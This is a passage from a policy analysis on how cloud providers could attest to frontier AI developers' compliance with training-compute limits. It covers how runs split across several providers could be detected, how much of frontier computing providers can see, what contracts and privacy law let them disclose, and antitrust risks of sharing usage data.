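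The landlord of such a building knows how much power it supplies, and the company that leases out the chips knows how many it delivered. The operator's staff can count the racks and may also run the network, depending on the contract. But these companies may not bill by the chip-hour, so the record that Heim and colleagues considered hardest to falsify may not exist. C would have to estimate A's capacity from a lease, a delivery note and an electricity meter. C might still find these witnesses easier to believe than a hyperscaler, since a property investor or chip lessor usually has no frontier model of its own.

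Specialist GPU clouds, sometimes called neoclouds, rent out the machines themselves. CoreWeave is a large one whose customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A neocloud has much the same billing, allocation and power records as a hyperscaler, and network records if it runs the switches. Like a hyperscaler, it also can't easily trust readings from chips whose software the customer controls.

Anthropic similarly rents more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 from a single supplier, SpaceX. SpaceX has an unusual advantage as a witness because it used the site for its own AI work before Anthropic arrived. If it kept measurements from that work, it could compare the power and traffic of known training runs with those of Anthropic's workloads. SpaceX is also a rival, so C and A might both worry about what it would do with the comparison.

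Amazon probably knows more about New Carlisle than any other outside operator knows about a frontier developer's site. It owns the campus, runs the cloud and designed the Trainium chips. Anthropic appears to be the only or main user, so Amazon wouldn't have to separate Anthropic's power use and traffic from those of many other customers. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "gain insight" into its business and computing needs.

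Hyperscalers also know the purpose of some of Anthropic's computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services. Epoch AI estimates that serving those customers took about 10 percent of Anthropic's computing in 2025, and notes that a developer may be unable to move such capacity to research. If the provider controls those machines, it can exclude them from a search for forbidden training without classifying their work from telemetry.

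But an invoice isn't enough to detect a training run at New Carlisle. At 40 percent utilization, the campus's 818,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than four days. If Anthropic had reserved the campus for a year, Amazon would bill it the same amount whether or not the run took place. To rule out such a run, Amazon would need measurements at least every few days and a reliable way to tell training from inference.

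The provider that signs a customer's contract may not operate the machines. Epoch AI considers Microsoft almost certainly CoreWeave's largest customer in early 2026. If Microsoft places a customer's work on capacity it rents from CoreWeave, Microsoft has the invoice but CoreWeave has the meters and perhaps the switches, so C might need a statement from both companies.

### No outside witness for a hyperscaler's own training

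Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all promised to limit their training. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX could report on what Anthropic rented from them, and Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave could do the same for OpenAI. But Google trains Gemini mainly on chips it designed, in data centers it runs, so no outside cloud company could report on most of that training.

Google keeps internal records of how it divides its computing, and an auditor could ask to see them. But no paying customer checks these records the way one would check a cloud invoice. If Google assigned 50,000 chips to a secret run and recorded them as serving search users, nobody outside the company would dispute the record.

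Outsiders know little about even the total amount of computing. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's computing at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Its range for OpenAI, which has published its capacity in gigawatts, is narrower, at 1.25 to 2.2 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing went to its cloud business in 2025. But the cloud business also runs Gemini for companies, and Google didn't make clear whether it measured that share in power, money or operations. An agreement would have to settle these definitions before C could learn much from Google's own figures.

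The same problem affects other developers that own their sites. Meta uses large numbers of chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Epoch AI estimates that Meta's frontier AI division received between 33 and 80 percent of the company's computing. The recommendation systems use transformers, the type of model behind chatbots, and Meta trains them on thousands of GPUs. An observer who recognized training from power use and network traffic could still mistake a forbidden run for work on advertising, or the reverse.

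These companies do rent some capacity. Google agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. Meta has contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, although Epoch AI estimates that rented chips supplied only about 9 percent of Meta's frontier computing at the end of 2025. The figure for SpaceXAI is about 10 percent, including some smaller sites. Outside providers could vouch for what runs on the rented chips, but a developer planning to break its promise would use its own chips.

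Epoch AI lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as users of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center. Microsoft could report how many chips OpenAI had there, but it would be reporting on itself for the rest. OpenAI would have reason to object if Microsoft reported some of its own training as OpenAI's, but it might take an auditor to notice if Microsoft reported the chips it trained on as idle or as serving other customers.

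Chip suppliers could help with the inventory. Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD know how many chips they ship, and Epoch AI uses their revenue to estimate what Google and Meta own. But shipments are a rough guide to working capacity. Epoch AI estimates that between 55 and 88 percent of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were operational. Sales records, like satellite images, also don't show how the chips are used.

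Provider attestation would therefore reveal more about developers that rent their computing than about those that own it. Anthropic might reasonably refuse to let Google report on its training while nobody reported on Google's. An agreement on those terms would also reward developers for moving their most sensitive runs to their own buildings. Anthropic already expects Anthropic Direct to take a growing share of its investment, for reasons of cost and independence from competitors. For Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, C would need either an auditor with access to internal logs or proof from the hardware, and it might prefer to use the same method for every developer.

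### Finding a run that several providers share

A developer that rents compute could also try to split a forbidden training run among several providers so that none hosts enough of it to notice. Heim and colleagues doubted that anyone could find enough providers to do this. Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect such attempts.

An evader would probably split a model's training between providers, either by starting with one and continuing with another, or by using several at once and having their clusters exchange updates. It might also disguise the work, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that training looks like serving customers.

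In this method, each provider first sorts its customers' jobs. It accepts a customer's declaration that a job is training. For other jobs, it compares the total operations, the operations per second and the bandwidth between machines with three thresholds. A job that reaches all three counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for total operations has to be far below the agreed limit so that the pieces of a divided run still reach it. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴.

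The next step adds together each customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. An inspector looks more closely if the total reaches the limit, or if the combined speed would be enough to train a frontier model within three or four years. Seferis and Fist would tolerate slower evasion because the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

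If A splits a run between B and another provider, using 60 percent of the limit at each, both providers flag it because each half is 60 times the sorting threshold. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the limit, so A faces an inspection.

To make this possible, the providers would have to share the following data with one another or send it to a central body:

- an identifier for the customer that is the same at every provider
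- the start and end times of each large job
- the job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines
- the amount of data it exchanged with jobs elsewhere

None of this information includes code, training data or model weights, and a coded identifier could replace the customer's name. The information would still give competitors a detailed picture of A's operations, and competition law may restrict sharing it directly. The identifier would also have to cover A's subsidiaries and partners, since otherwise A could rent under another name.

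Seferis and Fist make a good argument that disguising a training job won't work. Fake traffic adds activity but can't remove the computation that training needs, so the job will still reach the threshold. They are also fairly confident that clusters training together can be detected. Researchers have cut the communication between distant clusters about 500-fold, but only with small models and four servers of eight GPUs each. The remaining transfers would be large and come at regular intervals.

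How easily a provider could spot those transfers depends on the developer's other traffic. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each taking two bytes, and a cluster normally sends a full set of updates 100,000 times during training. Those updates total 200 petabytes. A 500-fold cut would leave 400 terabytes, or about 50 megabytes a second over 90 days. Seferis and Fist would set their threshold low enough to catch this, but a developer that serves customers through several clouds might send that much between them anyway. Providers would need to measure the traffic of individual clusters, because a total for the whole account could hide the training traffic.

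Seferis and Fist concede that their method fails if clusters can train with almost no communication. For example, a developer might train the parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and join them at the end. Nobody has shown that this works at the frontier. They suggest that hardware attestation might become necessary if it did.

A more immediate problem is that the method would flag every frontier developer all the time. A customer needs only about 2,700 H100s at 40 percent utilization to complete 10²⁶ operations in three years. Anthropic used more than 400 times that capacity at the end of 2025. Unless the providers could reliably exclude inference, Anthropic would trigger an inspection just by serving its customers.

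Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because only a few companies can afford frontier training and an unnecessary inspection does little harm compared with a missed run. This makes sense for a regulator looking for an unknown developer. C already knows that A trains models and wants to know whether one run was too large, so a label of "to be inspected" doesn't answer its question. The providers would need a classifier that separates training from inference at frontier scale, and researchers haven't yet tested one. Seferis and Fist note that the public datasets for building one don't represent frontier training.

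Even with a perfect classifier, the method could not distinguish one divided run from two separate ones. If A trained two unrelated models in succession, each at 60 percent of the limit, the method would add them together. An inspector would have to establish whether the second job started from the first one's weights, which only A's own records or some form of proof from the hardware could show.

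The method also needs every relevant provider to take part. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten can host frontier training, though they say the exact number isn't important. At least nine companies already have large contracts from the developers in the table: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. There are also many smaller ones, and Cape Fear Advisors quote Elon Musk's October 2026 reference to "200+ neoclouds". A could place part of a run with any company that stays out. It could also use a site it operates itself, because the pooled records would show only the rented part of the run.

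Pooling is therefore more useful for choosing what to investigate than for reaching a conclusion. An auditor could use it to identify which of A's jobs, at which providers, might be part of the same training run, and then ask A to account for them.

### How much of frontier training providers could cover

By a rough estimate, outside providers could report on about half of the computing used by the leading Western developers. At the end of 2025, the five developers that Epoch AI studies used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 2.9 million, or 48 percent, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) confirms that they own very little of their hardware. Adding the capacity that Meta and SpaceXAI rented brings the share to about 50 percent.

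OpenAI and Anthropic would together account for 30 percent of the total if they were at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges and the other three were at the top, and 64 percent in the opposite case. All five estimates are unlikely to be wrong in either of these patterns, so the true share is probably closer to the middle. The calculation excludes Microsoft's own models and Chinese developers.

These figures also cover all computing, and the share for training could be different. OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and inference in 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Google and Meta haven't published comparable figures, so outsiders can't calculate a share for training alone.

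The share may have risen during 2026. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing, and *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint* (Parekh, 2026) describes Anthropic's capacity growing from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026. Google and Meta were expanding too, and Epoch AI has no formal estimate for the end of the year. Over time, leased buildings could reduce what cloud companies can report, even if Anthropic and OpenAI still own almost no chips.

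Google, Amazon and Microsoft could cover less than half by themselves, because Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX also host large parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's work. The published figures don't allow a precise split. Amazon's two sites for Anthropic held about 11 percent of the five developers' total at the end of 2025, which gives some idea of what one provider can see.

Seeing a high share of a developer's computing would not be enough if the agreed limit on training runs were low. Completing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, less than 3 percent of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Providers could account for 97 percent of Anthropic's computing and still miss the run. With a limit of 10²⁷, a forbidden run would need more than a quarter of Anthropic's computing, so a gap of 3 percent would matter much less. Outside providers would miss a Google run of either size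 if it took place in Google's own data centers.

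## What contracts and privacy law let a provider disclose

When a developer trains on rented machines, the cloud provider holds the records under a contract with that developer. Whether the provider may show them to another party, or to an auditor acting for that party, depends on the contract and on laws about communications, trade secrets and personal data. If the developer consents in writing, these rules would let the provider disclose nearly everything a basic attestation needs. Otherwise, the provider could rarely be sure that it was allowed to disclose the records. A government that tried to compel more than routine usage figures could face constitutional objections.

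### What the public terms promise

In their published standard terms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft distinguish a customer's content from its account details and from the records the provider creates while running the service.

Content gets the strongest protection. In the June version of its customer agreement, AWS (2026) defines content as the software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer transfers to its services, plus any computational results the customer derives from them. A's code and training data are therefore content, as are the weights of any model A trains. Google Cloud defines what it calls Customer Data similarly. Microsoft (2020) defined Customer Data as everything a customer provides through its use of the service, which is less explicit about computational results.

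AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2025) covers account details, such as names, contact information and billing information, and data that Amazon collects automatically, such as usage metrics and logs. Google Cloud groups both kinds under the term Service Data, which it defines as personal information. Microsoft uses "service-generated data" for data it generates or derives by operating its online services.

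| Information | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Use: to provide or maintain the service, or obey the law. Disclosure: only where a law or binding order requires it. | Use: to provide, secure and monitor the service. Disclosure: to staff, contractors and advisers who need it, or under legal process. | Use: to provide the service, and for limited business operations. Disclosure: as the customer directs, as the data protection terms allow, or where the law requires it. |
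| Account details | Use: to run, improve and market services, and prevent fraud. Disclosure: to contractors and affiliates, to obey the law, or to enforce terms and protect rights; otherwise after notice and a chance to refuse. | Use: to provide and improve the service. Disclosure: with consent, to contractors, or for legal reasons. | Use: billing and account management. Disclosure: as for content, if the details are personal data. |
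| Usage records | Personal information: as for account details. Company totals: no clear rule. | Personal information: as for account details. Company totals: only the general confidentiality clause. | Personal or confidential data: as for content. Other data: no clear rule. |

### Why usage records get weaker protection

A company's monthly total of chip-hours doesn't fit neatly into Amazon's categories. Amazon measures the total itself, so the company doesn't upload it as content or supply it when managing its account. Amazon's privacy notice mentions usage metrics but covers personal information, and a company's total doesn't identify a person. The confidentiality section of the customer agreement protects only Amazon's information. Neither document clearly stops Amazon from telling someone how many chip-hours a corporate customer used.

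The same agreement is stricter with customers, whom it forbids to communicate publicly about their use of AWS services. Under the standard terms, A would therefore need Amazon's permission to publish its AWS chip-hours, as Dean and Larsen's disclosures might require.

Google Cloud and its customers owe each other a duty of confidentiality. Google's duty covers information that A discloses to it and that a reasonable observer would treat as confidential. An order for 50,000 chips would probably qualify, as would emails about a training schedule. The chip-hour total is less certain to qualify, because Google measures it with its own tools and could argue that A never disclosed it. Google also promises not to discuss a customer's use of the service in press releases, blog posts, speeches or investor calls without written consent, but that list doesn't include private reports to an auditor.

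According to its product terms, Microsoft's data protection addendum covers Customer Data, data from professional services, and personal data. Service-generated data also includes non-personal data, according to Microsoft's *Understand data lifecycle*. A's chip-hours probably belong with that non-personal data, outside the three protected groups. But the addendum's disclosure rules also cover other information that is confidential under the main contract, so A's protection may depend on how that contract defines confidential information.

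B can collect what Heim and colleagues call "non-confidential information" without opening A's files, but that doesn't settle whether B may pass it on. Providers allow themselves considerable freedom to analyze such records internally. Google uses algorithms to recognize patterns in Service Data, according to the text quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Microsoft's *Learn key privacy terms and categories of data* allows the company to use every category of data for a limited set of business operations. Neither company says that these uses include reporting on a customer to its competitors.

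The public terms may not apply to the largest developers. Google Cloud exempts customers that have signed their own version of the agreement, and AWS treats even the existence of negotiations as confidential. A customer spending billions of dollars can demand confidentiality for its usage records, and C can't find out whether it did because contracts like Anthropic's are unpublished. B should therefore get A's written consent even for records that the public terms don't protect.

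### The Stored Communications Act

The main US statute on voluntary disclosure by cloud companies is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It applies to companies that offer the public electronic communication, or storage and processing over a network. The act distinguishes the contents of communications, defined as their substance, purport or meaning, from other records about a customer.

Its protection for contents covers what a customer sends for storage or processing and what the processing creates. A's training data probably qualifies, and its model weights may too. B may not knowingly disclose contents to anyone unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent or B's need to disclose them to provide the service or protect its own rights or property. B may also disclose contents to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death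 or serious injury requires disclosure. A training run slightly above an agreed limit would be unlikely to meet that test.

The act has different rules for contents and for other records, such as invoices and chip-hours. B needs consent, legal process or another exception to give invoices or chip-hours to a US federal, state or local agency, but it may give them to anyone else. Under the act alone, B could tell a competitor how many chips A used but couldn't volunteer the same figure to the Commerce Department. If A and C chose a government agency as auditor, B would need A's consent under the act as well as the contract. With a private auditor, the act would restrict only the disclosure of contents.

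Detailed telemetry is harder to classify. A total of chip-hours reveals nothing about the substance of A's data, but a detailed power recording might reveal a model's design or weights, so A could argue that sharing it discloses contents. B can avoid the dispute by processing the recording itself and reporting only a total or a yes-or-no result.

The act also may not cover a company that operates one building for one developer under a private contract, because that company may not be offering a service to the public. The main limits on what it could disclose would then be the contract and trade secret law.

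### Trade secrets and European rules

US and EU trade secret law both protect information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The date of a large training run could qualify, and so could how a developer divides its computing among providers. If a provider disclosed such a secret despite a duty to protect it, the developer could sue.

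Consent removes most of this risk for B, because the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines wrongful disclosure as disclosure without the owner's express or implied consent. But if B sent A's figures to C and C had no duty to keep them confidential, A could lose its trade secret protection against everyone else. The clause that authorizes disclosure should therefore also require the recipient to keep the figures confidential.

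The same act protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to a government official or a lawyer. An employee of B who noticed a forbidden run couldn't count on that protection, because breaking a private agreement isn't by itself a violation of law. A and C could write protection for such reports into the agreement, but it would bind only the companies that signed.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation applies to information about people. It generally does not cover a company's chip-hours, but it does cover a log showing which engineer started each job. B can avoid most of the problem by reporting company-wide totals without usernames.

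The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets customers who change cloud providers take their data with them, including metadata from their use of the service. This could help A collect some of its own records, but it doesn't entitle C to them. The act also requires cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or national law. A US order for records in Ireland could therefore give B conflicting duties, while a disclosure that A requested would not create that conflict.

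The EU's AI Act also uses computing thresholds. A developer must notify the European Commission when its training passes the threshold for models that pose systemic risk, but the act doesn't place the same duty on the developer's cloud provider.

### What a government could order

US criminal investigators can already subpoena B for a customer's name, source of payment and type of service. They generally need a court order based on specific facts to get more detailed usage records, and a warrant to get contents. These powers wouldn't help C with a voluntary limit, because exceeding it isn't a crime.

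If the limit were a binding contract, C could sue A and send B a civil subpoena. The Stored Communications Act doesn't prevent B from handing over invoices in response, although courts have generally refused to let private litigants use civil subpoenas to get the contents of communications from providers. A lawsuit could take months, and by then A might have finished the run.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines how the US Constitution would limit a new law requiring regular monitoring. It concludes that the government could probably require routine usage metrics, but that forcing providers to open encrypted data or judge what a model can do would raise serious problems. No court appears to have ruled on such a scheme, so Lu argues mostly from cases about telephones, email and images of child abuse.

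The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give them to the phone company. Lu reasons that usage logs and records of how much computing a customer bought are similar to dialed numbers, since providers keep these records for ordinary business purposes.

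Lu considers encrypted content different because the customer has deliberately tried to keep others out. The Supreme Court gave stronger protection to the contents of cell phones in 2014 and to records of their location in 2018, partly because such data reveals so much. Lu expects courts to apply similar reasoning to the cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy, because it resembles translating a message into another language. Other scholars reply that an outsider can learn a language but can't guess a modern encryption key.

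Some telemetry falls between these categories. Lu cites *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court treated thermal imaging of a house as a search even though the officers never entered. That decision relied heavily on the special status of the home, so it may not extend to data centers. But thermal imaging resembles measuring a chip's electrical current to infer what it is computing. A law requiring raw power recordings would be easier to challenge than one requiring a monthly total.

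The Fourth Amendment restricts private companies only when they act for the government. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google didn't become a government agent by scanning files for child abuse images. The law required Google to report images it found but not to search for them. Lu considers the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule similar, because it required providers to report runs they knew about without ordering a search. This comparison seems too generous, because the draft's "should have known" standard gave providers a strong reason to search.

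Federal appeals courts disagree on whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. Courts would face much the same question if B's automatic classifier flagged one of A's jobs and an agency then demanded the code.

B could also object on its own behalf, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. Lu thinks a report that a training run took place at a certain time and used a certain amount of computing would meet this test. That is convincing for the amount of computing, which is metered. But B may have to infer from telemetry whether the job was training, and that inference has a measurable error rate, so a careful law would require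 B to report its measurements and its level of confidence.

A duty to judge whether a model could assist cyberattacks would be harder to defend. The provider usually can't see the model, and experts might disagree about its capabilities. Lu expects courts to examine such a requirement more strictly because the provider would have to give an opinion. The 2024 draft came close to imposing this duty because it didn't specify who would assess a model's capabilities.

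Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI demanded software to bypass an iPhone's security, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts had fully resolved the question. The compelled-speech claim is the most contested part of the analysis. Courts have treated some code as expression, but they distinguish it from code that merely performs a function, and several scholars consider encryption backdoors functional. Lu replies that a provider's encryption also expresses its public commitment to privacy. Even if that reply fails, a backdoor into every customer's data would be hard to justify as a way to monitor a few frontier developers.

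Neither amendment would stop A from voluntarily letting B report to a private auditor, since no government would be compelling anyone. If an agency pressured A to sign, for example by making consent a condition of a federal contract, A could later argue that its consent wasn't voluntary.

### A consent clause that could work

General terms of service are a weak basis for consent. Lu describes a split among US courts, some of which hold that users give up privacy rights by accepting a company's terms. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014), a federal court compared two policies. It found consent only under the one that clearly warned users the company would actively assist law enforcement. That case concerned an individual user and the police, but the lesson applies to A as well. A clause should name the recipient and list the exact records, in terms such as these:

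1. A authorizes and instructs B to send the records listed below to the auditor named in this agreement, and to nobody else. The auditor may tell the other parties only whether the records match A's own account and how large any unexplained gap is.
2. Every two weeks, B will report the chip-hours it allocated to A and its affiliates, by type of chip and by building. It will also report the largest number of chips A held on one fast network, and state which figures it measured and which it estimated.
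3. The auditor may use the records only to check the agreed training limit and must keep them confidential. B may not use anything it learns in preparing the reports to develop or sell its own models.
4. B will keep the underlying records for two years. The auditor will delete its copies after the same period unless a dispute is still open.
5. B will send each report to A and the auditor at the same time. A may contest a figure within ten business days, and the auditor will investigate, but A may not block or delay the report.
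6. A may withdraw its consent with 30 days' notice. B will inform the auditor on the day it receives the notice and will still report on the period before consent ends.

The instruction in the first paragraph gives B the customer consent that the Stored Communications Act recognizes. It also limits what C learns. If the auditor gave C a total of 432 million chip-hours, C could multiply it by a price of $2 per chip-hour and estimate that A had spent $864 million with B. If the auditor reported only that the records matched, C would learn what it needs without learning A's budget.

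Without the fourth paragraph, B might delete telemetry before anyone asks about it. Two years is an estimate of how long a dispute might take. A shorter period would reduce the damage from a leak, but the evidence might be gone before C discovers a suspicious new model.

The sixth paragraph makes sure the auditor finds out immediately if A withdraws. A and C could also agree that withdrawal releases C from its own promise.

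B would have to negotiate this clause, because A couldn't simply add it to its next order. AWS rejects terms that a customer adds to an order and can change its standard agreement by posting a new version on its website. Google Cloud generally requires both parties to sign an amendment that expressly says it amends the agreement. The clause would also have to let A share B's confidential information, such as the layout of B's data centers, where the auditor needs it.

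C also needs a remedy if B's statement is false. AWS's standard agreement gives outsiders almost no rights and limits liability to what the customer paid for the relevant services over 12 months. Google's terms give outsiders no rights unless the contract expressly says so. A separate promise from B to C and the auditor, with its own penalty, would make the statement more credible. B might charge a lot to accept that liability, or refuse.

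### What A could still withhold

Even after signing the clause, A could keep its code, data, weights and prices private. It wouldn't have to say what any job was for or which employees ran it. It also wouldn't have to hand over readings from its own software or let B inspect a protected computing environment.

The records in the clause could rule out a forbidden run by a small customer but not by a frontier developer. A could also let B search its network records and report whether any connected group of chips used more than 14 million H100 chip-hours, the minimum for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If B reported that none had, the auditor could rule out such a run within any one group without learning the size or design of A's jobs.

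But B's staff would see more than the auditor, so A might reasonably want independent staff or strict internal barriers around the analysts. If A refused the search, the auditor would have to rely on A's own logs for anything beyond the totals.

A clause in the contract with B covers only B's machines, so the agreement would have to require A to give the same consent for every provider it uses, including any it hires later.

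## Competition law when a rival's usage data changes hands

A's written consent settles the matter between A and B, but competition law protects people who never signed the contract. If A, B and C share information that helps them compete less, their customers may pay more or wait longer for better models, and A can't agree to that on its customers' behalf. Consent may even weaken the companies' legal position, because a clause requiring B to send A's records to C is written evidence that rivals arranged the exchange.

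Sharing A's usage data with its rival C can raise competition concerns because C could use information about A's capacity and training schedule to time its own launches and set its prices. An agreement among rivals to train less can also raise concerns because it looks like an agreement to produce less. The involvement of B, the cloud provider, adds to both problems because B competes with A as well as supplying it.

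### The American tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal per se, and courts won't consider the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, and the defendants can reply that it also helped it. The plaintiff can then show that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefits.

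A simple exchange of information usually falls under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that even sharing price data doesn't always harm competition. Courts consider how concentrated the market is and the kind of information exchanged. Current figures about a named company are riskier than old averages. A report every two weeks on a frontier developer would be risky on both factors, because there are only a handful of such developers and the figures would be current and specific to one company.

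Sending the data through another company doesn't necessarily avoid antitrust liability. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court allowed a suit to proceed over salary data that oil companies had allegedly exchanged with a consultant's help. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, a software company, alleging that it used landlords' private data to recommend rents to their competitors. RealPage agreed to settle in 2025. Lawyers call this arrangement hub-and-spoke. A company would be the hub if it collected records from several AI developers and shared them among those developers.

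Until 2023, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offered a safe zone for information exchange in health care, which other industries used as a guide. A third party had to manage the data, which had to be more than three months old and combine figures from at least five companies, with none contributing more than a quarter. Biweekly figures about A alone would not have qualified even under that policy.

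### A training limit as a limit on output

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that developers who agreed to pause would be rivals promising one another to hold back new products. A court that saw this as a limit on output would find it illegal per se. A cap on the size of training runs is milder, because developers could still sell their existing models and compete to improve smaller ones. A court might therefore apply the rule of reason, but the cap would still delay the developers' next products.

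Felstead tests the point on a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). When a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause work on it and other developers would pause work on similar models. If each developer decided for itself whether to pause, there would be no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement to pause would carry the most risk. In an intermediate version, each developer would sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a formal agreement, although one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

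In Felstead's analysis, the commitments, notices, verification and penalties that make a pause credible also prove that an agreement exists. This is the analysis's most awkward point for cloud attestation, because B's signed statements would help a plaintiff sue all three as well as helping C trust A.

The rule of reason might not save the agreement either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to weigh the risk of years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and suits by state attorneys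 general.

On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely largely on events of September 12, when Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's chief executive Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chair Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him.

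*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses and describes the alleged agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew the risk. These are allegations, and public enthusiasm for a slowdown may fall well short of an agreement. But Google and SpaceX both rent chips to Anthropic, and regular statements from either about Anthropic's training would give plaintiffs much stronger evidence than essays and social media posts.

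### European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and looser forms of coordination that restrict competition by object or by effect. An agreement restricts competition by object if it is harmful enough by nature that the European Commission doesn't have to prove its effects. The article mentions limits on production and technical development.

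In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. It treated this agreement to limit technical development as a restriction by object. Rivals that agreed to limit AI training would have to explain why their case was different. They could point out that the carmakers withheld a benefit from the public, while a training limit is supposed to prevent harm.

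European law is also stricter than US law about exchanging information. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors list current and future production capacity among the data whose exchange can be a restriction by object. The EU's Court of Justice presumes that a company that stays in the market takes account of what it learns from a competitor. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the court held that a single meeting could be enough for this presumption to apply.

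The guidelines also cover exchanges through a common supplier. In *VM Remonts* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a company is liable for a service provider that helps competitors coordinate if it controlled the provider, if it knew of the plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the coordination and accepted the risk. A and C would easily meet the knowledge test, since B's reports would be meant to inform C about A. An independent auditor could also be liable. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), the court upheld fines against a consultancy that had organized meetings and collected data for a cartel, even though it didn't sell the cartel's products.

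However, Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement if it contributes to economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefits to society as well as buyers' savings on electricity. That precedent gives European developers a better safety argument than *Professional Engineers* gives American ones. But companies no longer apply to the Commission for such approvals, so A and C would have to judge for themselves whether they met the conditions, and defend their judgment if someone challenged it.

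### Three ways to deliver the evidence

No court appears to have ruled on an arrangement like this, so the assessments below are inferences from the general rules.

| What B provides | What C learns | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's usage records, sent to C | A's capacity, the timing of its runs and roughly what it spends | High risk, even without a training limit | High risk, probably a restriction by object |
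| A yes-or-no statement, sent to C | Whether A stayed within the limit on B's machines | Low risk from the data, but the limit stays exposed | Lower risk from the data, but the limit stays exposed |
| Full records, sent only to a neutral body | The body's conclusion | Most defensible, but the limit stays exposed | Most defensible, but the body shares liability if the agreement is illegal |

Raw records give C far more information than it needs. If A's allocation at one site rose from 50,000 chips to 200,000 in March, C could infer that a large run had started and estimate when the new model would go on sale. C could then delay a price cut until just before A's launch.

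C learns little from a yes-or-no statement beyond what A has already promised. If A has promised not to start a run above 10²⁶ FLOP for six months, C already expects no larger model from A in that period, and B's "yes" only makes C more confident. But the agreement has to fix the question in advance. If C could keep asking whether A's usage was above or below a figure C chose, seven answers would narrow the range by a factor of 128, and C would soon know A's usage to within 1 percent.

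This design provides weak evidence because B often can't answer the question for a large customer without A's own logs, and C would have to accept B's answer without seeing the basis for it. A neutral body can compare B's invoices with A's logs and question both companies. Alaga and Schuett similarly suggest that notifying developers through a third party could ease some antitrust concerns.

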